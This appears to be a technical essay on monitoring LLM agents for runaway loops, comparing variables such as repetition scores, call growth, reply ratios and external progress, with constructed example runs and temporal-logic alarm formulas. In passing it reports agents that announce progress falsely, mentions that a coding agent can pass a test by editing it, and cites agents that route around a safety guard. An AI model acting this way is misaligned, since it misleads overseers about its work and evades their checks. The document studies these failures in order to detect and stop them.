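Repetition is visible in the record, and judges recognise it well. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026) scores each turn of an agent's run in three ways. The lexical and semantic scores compare the turn with the most similar earlier turn, using word overlap and embeddings respectively. For the third score, a strong language model judges whether the turn makes progress. The agents ran on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on successful runs by the larger model GPT-4.1.

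The small agents got stuck far more than GPT-4.1 did, and their lexical scores came close to 0.9. The three scores correlated with one another at 0.93 to 0.98. For agents this badly stuck, the judge therefore added little to a comparison of words, which takes much less compute.

Part of this agreement may reflect the length of the runs. With more earlier turns to compare against, the best match tends to be closer, so the lexical and semantic scores would rise somewhat even in a healthy run. Cao and colleagues mostly avoid this by using the gap between the small agent's scores and GPT-4.1's instead of the absolute scores, but a monitor seldom has a healthy run of the same kind of task to compare with.

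All three scores use the agent's thoughts and actions but not the tools' results. They can show that an agent keeps trying the same thing. An agent that tries something new every turn and fails every time would get a low score. The website loop that kept producing new analysis would probably get a low score too.

### How the chosen variable hides a loop

A check with memory can still miss a loop if it tracks the wrong number, such as an average over many agents. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* analyses 3,808 Codex sessions from the company's logs. In 52 of them, the agent worked in a mode that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after every turn while a goal is active, and these 52 sessions used half of the 59.2 billion input tokens. In another session with this mode, an agent was waiting for its child agents to finish. Checking whether they have finished is a well-formed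 action, but the software restarted the agent 173 times in 48 minutes, and each time it reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens.

The 52 sessions averaged about 570 million tokens each, and the others about 8 million. One such session alone would have raised the average over all sessions by about 2 per cent, which nobody would notice. The largest token count in any single session would have been a much better measure. Some of the 52 were probably long, useful jobs, so not all of their tokens were wasted.

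Rate limits miss any loop that stays below them, such as the relay in *Agents of Chaos*, which used fewer than 5 tokens a minute. Suppose an alarm goes off above 60 calls an hour. A loop that makes 50 calls an hour at 20 cents each never triggers it and costs $7,200 over 30 days. A limit low enough to catch this loop would also interrupt healthy agents, which often make more than 50 calls an hour, but a budget of $100 for the whole task would stop the loop after ten hours.

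Per-task limits fail when an agent hands its work to other tasks. Suppose every task may make up to 100 calls. An agent makes 40 calls and starts four child tasks, each of which does the same, until there are three generations of children. The 85 tasks make 3,400 calls in total, although none makes more than 40.

In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, the developer rulestack describes a single prompt that kept Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived child agents used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens, so a count that left them out would have covered only about a third of the total. The token counts don't show how much of the work was useful.

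Background processes are even easier to overlook. A user's report, *Unexpected Codex 5h Quota Exhaustion on Pro 5X*, describes jobs that maintain the agent's memory and don't appear among the visible conversations. One of them had read 168 million tokens, nearly all from the cache, when it hit the account's usage limit. Adding up the tokens in the visible conversations would have missed all of that usage.

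A variable can also stop rising because it has reached a limit (saturation). Suppose a model service accepts 100 requests a minute from a company whose healthy agents need 60. A runaway loop then starts sending 10 requests a minute and doubles that rate every minute.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from the loop | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| All requests sent | 70 | 80 | 100 | 140 | 220 |
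| Requests accepted | 70 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The number of accepted requests stays flat from minute 3, when the loop starts to crowd out the healthy agents. If the service accepts the same share of each agent's requests, only 27 of the healthy agents' 60 requests get through in minute 5. The monitor should therefore count all requests sent, including those the service refuses.

Self-reported progress is the least reliable variable, because the loop produces it. In another user's report, *Codex VS Code Extension Loops With Promises and Consumes Quota*, the agent kept writing "I will do it now" without changing any file, so a count of announced steps would have risen steadily. In Park and Choi's first run with the agent's own report as evaluator, the agent recorded six improvements in six cycles, but sign-ups rose from 33 to 47, 95 and 104, and then fell to 98, 97 and 91.

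### External progress and progress per unit of work

External progress is movement towards the task's goal, checked by something outside the loop, such as a test suite, an order database or a customer. Let E(t) be a measure of this kind, such as the number of completed orders, and let W(t) be the total work so far in calls, tokens or dollars. Progress per unit of work over the last d units of time is

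q(t) = (E(t) − E(t−d)) / (W(t) − W(t−d))

A monitor can raise an alarm when this stays too low:

G[0,T] ( q(t) < m )

where m is the smallest acceptable progress per unit of work. The ratio is undefined if the loop has done no work in the meantime, so the criterion should apply only above a minimum amount of work. An idle agent isn't a runaway.

For example, in the run with the six recorded improvements, time and work are both counted in cycles, the delay is three cycles, and m is one sign-up per cycle.

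| Cycle | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | 104 | 98 | 97 | 91 |
| Change over three cycles | +71 | +51 | +2 | −13 |
| Progress per cycle | 23.7 | 17.0 | 0.7 | −4.3 |

Sign-ups peak at cycle 3, and progress per cycle drops below the minimum at cycle 5. A criterion that requires two low values in a row is true from cycle 5 to cycle 6, with a robustness value of 0.33. A delay of one cycle would produce a low value as early as cycle 4. But more than half of the cycles in the experiment brought no gain, so a delay that short could also stop runs that would have improved again.

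This variable can detect a loop that repeats a useless step with constant resource use, which the growth template misses. It also doesn't flag rapid growth when the results keep pace, such as when an agent splits a large job into many parts and completes them.

The forum post *GPT-5.6* describes a case in which images completed per call would have been a much more useful measure than errors or total calls. According to the user's own logs, Codex made about 25,660 model calls in less than a day and didn't complete a single image. The sessions kept checking on images that they had never started to generate. The logs contained no errors about quotas, rate limits or image generation, so an alarm on those errors would not have gone off. Larger jobs earlier that month had made more calls and finished without trouble, so a call limit high enough to allow the user's normal work wouldn't have helped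 either. Images per call stayed at zero throughout, though some of the calls may have belonged to other tasks, for which images would be the wrong measure.

External progress should not be the only measure. In one experiment in *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raised token use up to 658-fold while the tasks still succeeded. The number of completed tasks would look normal in such a case, but completed tasks per token would fall by the same factor.

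### Sparse, late and missing results

Many tasks produce results too rarely for a monitor to raise an alarm quickly when results stop. Suppose a healthy agent completes one item per 100 calls on average, at random intervals. It then has a 5 per cent chance of completing nothing in 300 calls. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 0.1 per cent, the monitor has to wait for about 690 calls without a result, which cost $138 at 20 cents each. An agent that writes a single long report produces no result until the end. Intermediate measures, such as the number of sections a reviewer has approved, can help if someone outside the loop checks them.

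Other results arrive late or vary by chance. Park and Choi point out that their simulator responds instantly and without noise, unlike a real website, where visitors may take days to react. Suppose a change raises the chance that a visitor signs up from 10 to 11 per cent, and the site compares 1,000 visitors before the change with 1,000 after it. In about a quarter of such comparisons, the number of sign-ups will not rise, and a rule that accepts only measured gains would reject a real improvement.

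The measure can also be wrong. In the experiment, removing email verification added sign-ups, so the outside evaluator accepted the change. The stronger model rejected it because it would let in unverified accounts, and on a real website that might have been right. The agent must also be unable to edit the measure, since a coding agent can make a failing test pass by changing the test.

An agent doing useful work, such as tidying up a program or investigating a fault, may leave every test result unchanged for hours. Park and Choi suggest demanding results only after the outside measure has been flat for a set number of days. This allows time for such work but also lets a useless loop run for that long.

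When two copies of Claude may talk about whatever they like, they have no goal to measure progress against, so E(t) and progress per unit of work are undefined. A monitor could check whether any person still reads the messages, but this measures interest in the conversation, and people may enjoy reading one that goes nowhere. The operator can still decide in advance how long such a conversation may last and how much it may cost.

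## Choosing, combining and testing the variables

One way to choose variables is to look at loops that already exist in software and ask which numbers would rise if they ran away. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, four researchers built IAL-Scan, a program that searches source code for endless agent loops without running it. (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop".)

### Loops in real source code

IAL-Scan turns a project's code into a graph of model calls, tool calls, stored messages and the conditions for continuing. It looks for cycles in the graph that could keep making costly calls or adding to stored text, then checks whether a limit covers each entire cycle. A language model discards the likely false alarms, and people review what remains.

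In July 2026, the researchers reported results for 6,549 Python projects that use one of eight common agent frameworks. IAL-Scan flagged 74 cycles, and the reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

| Loop without an effective limit | Findings | Share | Variable to start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 25.0% | repeated calls with the same result |
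| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 23.5% | calls per task |
| Chat between several agents | 14 | 20.6% | reply ratio |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 | 13.2% | calls per task |
| Message that re-enters the system | 7 | 10.3% | reply depth |
| Agent that a runner, another agent or an evaluator starts again | 5 | 7.4% | calls per task, including child agents |

The last column is an inference from how each kind of loop works, because IAL-Scan doesn't measure anything.

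Context length would be a poor choice as the only variable, since just 19 of the 68 findings involved growing state, such as a list of messages that gets longer every round. In the other 49, each round would probably look much like the one before. The figure of 19 may be somewhat low, because some frameworks store a group chat's transcript themselves, and a search of the project's own code could miss it. A count of calls per task would cover nearly all the loops, since the researchers judged that 65 of the 68 could run up model costs.

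Even where the context grows, it may grow slowly. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty reply, the program adds "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts. If the conversation has 5,000 tokens and each attempt adds ten, the context grows by 0.2 per cent per round. It would never meet a threshold of 25 per cent growth per round, but the number of calls for one question would soon be clearly abnormal.

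These findings don't show how often agents run away. The 47 projects are 0.7 per cent of the sample, but some of the flagged code may never loop in practice, and a comparison with other methods found seven cases that IAL-Scan had missed. The researchers also excluded loops whose only fault is that they make no progress in meaning, because this can't be seen in source code. Two agents that reword the same disagreement until they reach a 1,000-turn limit would not be in the table. Someone who chose variables only from these 68 loops could therefore conclude that semantic drift and external progress don't matter.

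### Five constructed runs

The following runs are inventions that illustrate how the variables differ. Their numbers are not measurements.

- **Healthy long job.** An agent converts 1,430 files to a new format, at ten calls per file. It adds sub-agents as it goes, so its calls per hour rise from 100 to 200, 400 and 800, and then stay at 800 until it finishes after 20 hours. Each sub-agent receives one list of files and sends one report.
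- **Exact retry.** An agent repeats a failing call every ten seconds for 20 hours and always gets the same error.
- **Slow relay.** Two agents are supposed to agree on a project plan. They answer each other every 30 minutes for nine days, usually with a new idea. The model for this run is the relay between Ash and Flux that Shapira and colleagues describe.
- **Reworded back-and-forth.** Two agents send one message a minute for 20 hours, offering and declining the same two meeting dates in new words.
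- **Reply-all storm.** Six agents share a channel, and each answers 30 per cent of the others' messages with a new suggestion, half an hour later. The reply ratio is 5 × 0.3, or 1.5, so the traffic grows 2.25-fold every hour. It starts at 40 calls in the first hour and lasts for seven hours.

External progress means converted files that pass a check, a successful call, an approved plan or a confirmed date. Only the healthy job makes any external progress. In the table below, "yes" means the criterion is met. Criteria on hourly values must hold for three hours in a row.

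| Criterion | Healthy long job | Exact retry | Slow relay | Reworded back-and-forth | Reply-all storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per hour grow by over 25% | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| Over 5,000 calls in total | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Over half of steps repeat a call and its result | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Over half of steps closely resemble an earlier one in meaning | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
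| Reply ratio above 0.95 | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Less than one result per 100 calls | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Tokens and spending would mostly rise with the number of calls here. The healthy job meets three of the six criteria because it is large, expands quickly and does much the same thing to every file. The slow relay meets only two, although it lasts the longest.

External progress sorts all five runs correctly, but only because the healthy job finishes a file every few minutes. An agent that spends six hours tracing a fault may produce nothing until the end, and would look just like a runaway by this measure. Combining external progress with other variables can help separate the two.

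### A combined specification

In words, a loop is running away if, for three hours, it achieves almost nothing outside itself while its work keeps growing or most of its steps resemble earlier ones. In symbols:

G[0,2] ( q(t) < 1 and ( r(t) > 1.25 or s(t) > 0.5 ) )

Time t is in hours, and the window contains three hourly values. The variable q(t) is the number of results per 100 calls in the last hour. The growth ratio r(t) is the number of calls in the last hour divided by the number in the hour before, and s(t) is the share of the last hour's steps that are close in meaning to an earlier step.

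The robustness calculation uses assumed values of s: 0.9 for the healthy job, 1.0 for the retry, 0.1 for the relay, 0.9 for the back-and-forth and 0.2 for the storm. The formula takes the larger of the growth and repetition margins, and then the smaller of that and the progress margin. The growth figure for the healthy job comes from its second to fourth hours.

| Run | Progress margin (1 − q) | Growth margin (r − 1.25) | Repetition margin (s − 0.5) | Whole formula |
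|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy long job | −9 | 0.75 | 0.40 | −9 |
| Exact retry | 1 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slow relay | 1 | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| Reworded back-and-forth | 1 | −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reply-all storm | 1 | 1.00 | −0.30 | 1.00 |

The formula clears the healthy job and catches three of the four runaways. It misses the slow relay, whose work neither grows nor repeats. Adding the reply ratio n(t) as a third alternative fixes this:

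G[0,2] ( q(t) < 1 and ( r(t) > 1.25 or s(t) > 0.5 or n(t) > 0.95 ) )

The relay now scores 0.05, and the other four values stay the same. The formula is still false for a useful collaboration with a ratio near 1, as long as the collaboration keeps producing results.

The extra condition is slow, however. If the monitor estimates n from the last 50 messages old enough to have an answer, the relay needs about 25 hours to supply them, and the window adds two more. Under Zhao and colleagues' general rule, a formula that joins two conditions with "and" needs as much of a run as the longer condition does. An alarm after 27 hours is still much better than one after nine days.

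The position of "always" also matters. With "always" on the outside, each hour must show growth or repetition, but which one may change from hour to hour. A formula that required growth in all three hours or repetition in all three hours would miss a loop that grows for two hours, hits a limit and then repeats itself. The single agent that Xing and colleagues measured behaved a bit like this, since its token use grew until every call reached the context limit.

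The agent that traces a fault for six hours also passes if it works at a steady pace and mostly looks at new things. If it brings in more sub-agents every hour, its work grows without any results and it sets off a false alarm.

The progress condition needs reliable evidence. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a paper on coordinating coding agents, treats completion as a set of claims backed by evidence instead of relying on the agent's final answer, and ties each review to a specific revision. For the healthy job, a file would count toward progress only if its current version had passed the check.

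A language model can write the formula from an English description of all this, but the formula may not mean what was intended. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of such translations had the right meaning. The benchmark used a language for planning problems, so the rate for temporal logic may differ. A formula with the wrong meaning can still look sensible, but evaluating it on a few runs with known answers, as in the table, is an easy way to check it.

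### Most alarms may be false

Runaway loops are probably rare compared with healthy runs, which makes even an accurate alarm hard to use. If a company has 10,000 healthy runs and five runaway loops a day, an alarm that goes off in 1 per cent of healthy runs and catches 90 per cent of the loops will average 100 false alarms a day and 4.5 real ones.

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10,000 | 100 |
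| Runaway | 5 | 4.5 |

Only 4.5 of 104.5 alarms, about 4 per cent, come from real loops. Whoever investigates them will find 22 healthy runs for every loop, and may well stop checking after a week.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.045 per cent, or about one in 2,200 healthy runs. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below that level takes roughly 6,700 healthy runs, even if none of them sets off the alarm.

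Requiring two conditions at once reduces false alarms, but the reduction is smaller when the same healthy runs tend to meet both. Suppose there are 10,000 healthy runs and five loops a day, and that 1 per cent of healthy runs repeat themselves and 10 per cent go for hours without a result. If the two conditions were independent, 0.1 per cent of healthy runs would meet both, causing ten false alarms a day. About 31 per cent of alarms would then be real, if the formula still caught 90 per cent of the loops. But difficult tasks cause both conditions. If half of the repetitive runs also lack results, there are 50 false alarms a day, and only 8 per cent of alarms are real. Each alternative joined by "or" can add more false alarms. With three alternatives that each contribute 50 false alarms in different runs, only about 3 per cent of alarms are real.

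A second check can filter the alarms. IAL-Scan's graph analysis produced 340 candidates, which its language model cut to 74. The 68 confirmed loops make up 20 per cent of the original list and 92 per cent of the shorter one. However, the researchers seem to have reviewed only the 74, so the filter may have discarded real loops. When they ran the pipeline twice more, it kept only 64 and 60 of the 68. For agents, a slow and expensive judge could likewise read the 105 or so runs with an alarm instead of all 10,005, though it would still lack any facts missing from the record.

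The response to an alarm matters as much as its accuracy, because a false alarm does little harm if the response is mild. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system that runs genetics analyses with an openly released model, which tends to repeat a tool call when it should finish. The software detects the repeat and sends a nudge telling the model to summarise. This happened 14 times in six sessions. The loop ended in 12 of those cases and continued to the call limit in the other two. Some of the 12 might have ended without help, but that hardly matters when a hundred unnecessary nudges waste only a few thousand tokens. Cancelling a hundred jobs unnecessarily could waste days of work.

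Once a nudge has failed, stopping the whole run is safer than blocking one kind of action. In a study that Dantas and colleagues review, a guard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The study wasn't about loops, and Dantas and colleagues rate this evidence as very low certainty. Still, an agent blocked from emailing payment reminders might start texting them instead.

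### Testing an alarm with a fake model

Producing runaways on purpose is a faster way to test an alarm than waiting for real ones. *RADAgent* replaced the language model with two simple programs, one that kept looping until it received a nudge and one that ignored nudges. Without nudges, both ran to the call limit. With nudges, the first program stopped at turn 4 and the second still ran to the limit. The programs were designed to behave this way, so the results are not evidence about real models, but they confirm that the software detects the repeat, sends the nudge and enforces the limit.

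The loops that IAL-Scan found could serve as a larger test set. A fake model would return only empty replies to NVIDIA's assistant, and only invalid formats to a planner that waits for a valid one. Running each loop with and without the fault would show how many loops the alarm catches and how often it interrupts the fault-free version. These tests would still not cover conversations that make no progress but vary in wording, which are hard to simulate with a simple program.

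### Searching for runaway loops

A specification can also help find loops that nobody has thought of, if it is used to score runs in a search over simulated runs. Engineers call such a search falsification when they use it to find situations in which a machine breaks its specification.

A graded score shows which changes bring the search closer to meeting the criterion. For example, if four agents share a channel and each answers any other agent's message with probability p, the reply ratio is 3p. The criterion is that this ratio exceeds 0.95.

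| Answer probability | Reply ratio | True or false | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | false | −0.65 |
| 20% | 0.60 | false | −0.35 |
| 30% | 0.90 | false | −0.05 |
| 32% | 0.96 | true | 0.01 |

If 10 per cent and 20 per cent both return "false", a search program has no basis for choosing 20. The robustness value improves with each step towards the threshold, so the program can rank the two. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) gives this as the reason true-or-false verdicts don't suit hill-climbing, a common search method that repeatedly moves to a nearby setting with a better score.

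Combining variables makes the score less helpful, because "and" and "or" compare margins that have different units. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (2019) calls this the scale problem and notes that a search's efficiency can depend on the units of measurement. Suppose someone measures results in the combined formula per call instead of per 100 calls. The threshold becomes 0.01, so a run with no results has a progress margin of 0.01. The verdicts don't change, but because "and" takes the smaller margin, all four runaways now score exactly 0.01, and the search can't tell a loop that barely qualifies from an explosive one.

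*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) recommends converting signals and thresholds to numbers without units, for example by using known operating bounds. Suppose the largest plausible margins are 2 for growth, 0.5 for repetition, and 1 for both progress and the reply ratio. Dividing each margin by its maximum gives the following scores.

| Run | Original score | Scaled score |
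|---|---|---|
| Exact retry | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reworded back-and-forth | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Reply-all storm | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Slow relay | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The storm drops from first to third place. Neither order is more correct, because no fact determines how much growth is as bad as a given amount of repetition. Whoever sets the bounds therefore decides which loops the search looks for first.

Even with scaling, "or" takes only the largest margin, so a change that brings growth much closer to its threshold doesn't change the score while another margin is larger. Running separate searches for growth, repetition and the reply ratio avoids this but takes three times as much computation.

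Chance also affects the scores, because the same setup can lead to different conversations. A search that keeps the best of many single runs will tend to keep lucky ones. Averaging ten runs of each promising setup is safer, although ten runs will probably still miss a loop that occurs in one run out of 50.

The choice of variable matters even more in a search than in an alarm, because a search selects for extreme values. If the score is the total number of tokens or calls, the easiest way to raise it is to assign more work. Of the five constructed runs, the healthy job has the highest total, with 14,300 calls, compared with about 9,300 for the storm and 432 for the relay. A search for high totals would move towards longer file conversions and rank the relay last.

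The combined formula gives the healthy job a score of −9, but a search can exploit it too, for example by choosing tasks that nobody can complete. If the task is to fix a bug that doesn't exist, external progress is zero whatever the agents do. Never giving up on such a task is a real fault, but these cases can crowd out loops in ordinary work, so it makes sense to run separate searches on tasks that someone has already solved and on impossible ones.

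### Are hard limits enough?

One can argue that all of this is unnecessary, because a hard limit on calls, time or money stops any loop it covers without needing embeddings, baselines or estimates of a reply ratio. IAL-Scan's reviewers confirmed 68 loops, all of which lacked an effective limit. The researchers recommend limits on turns, retries, running time and stored messages, and the popular frameworks already have settings for many of these. In *RADAgent*, the call limit stopped the two loops that had continued after a nudge.

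Limits are the right backstop, and no alarm should replace them, but a single limit has to suit very different runs. In the constructed examples, a limit of 5,000 calls stops the healthy job after about 500 of its 1,430 files, while the relay and the back-and-forth never reach it. The limit stops the storm in the seventh hour, whereas the combined formula would confirm the storm after four hours and about 790 calls.

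Legitimate work may also get longer as agents improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present evidence from tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast. If the longest tasks that agents can complete double in length every four months, and the number of calls grows in proportion, a limit set at eight times what today's longest tasks need would start to interrupt the longest tasks after a year. Agents may learn to use fewer calls for the same task, which would delay this, but a fixed limit would still need regular revision.

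A limit can also fail to cover the loop, as the per-call token limit in Codex did. IAL-Scan gives the example of a limit on turns inside an agent that an outer loop keeps restarting. A growth criterion that covers only the inner agent misses the same loop, so this problem isn't a reason to prefer growth criteria. Limits and growth criteria both need a scope that includes the outer loop.

A better limit would apply to the work done since the last external result. If the budget is 200 calls and resets after every result, the healthy job can run to the end, because it finishes a file every ten calls. The exact retry stops after 33 minutes, the storm in its third hour, the back-and-forth after 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the relay after about four days. *Loop Engineering* applies a related idea to permissions. Each approval has a limited scope and expires once the agent uses it, so the next action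 needs a new one.

This simple rule handles the five runs as well as the combined formula does, and it is about as fast or faster on all of them except the relay. There is therefore little reason to use growth criteria in daily operation when results are frequent and easy to check. They are more useful for jobs such as tracing a fault, where a limit of 200 calls without a result would be far too strict. An operator could allow such a job 5,000 calls and use the combined formula to stop it earlier if its work starts to grow or repeat.
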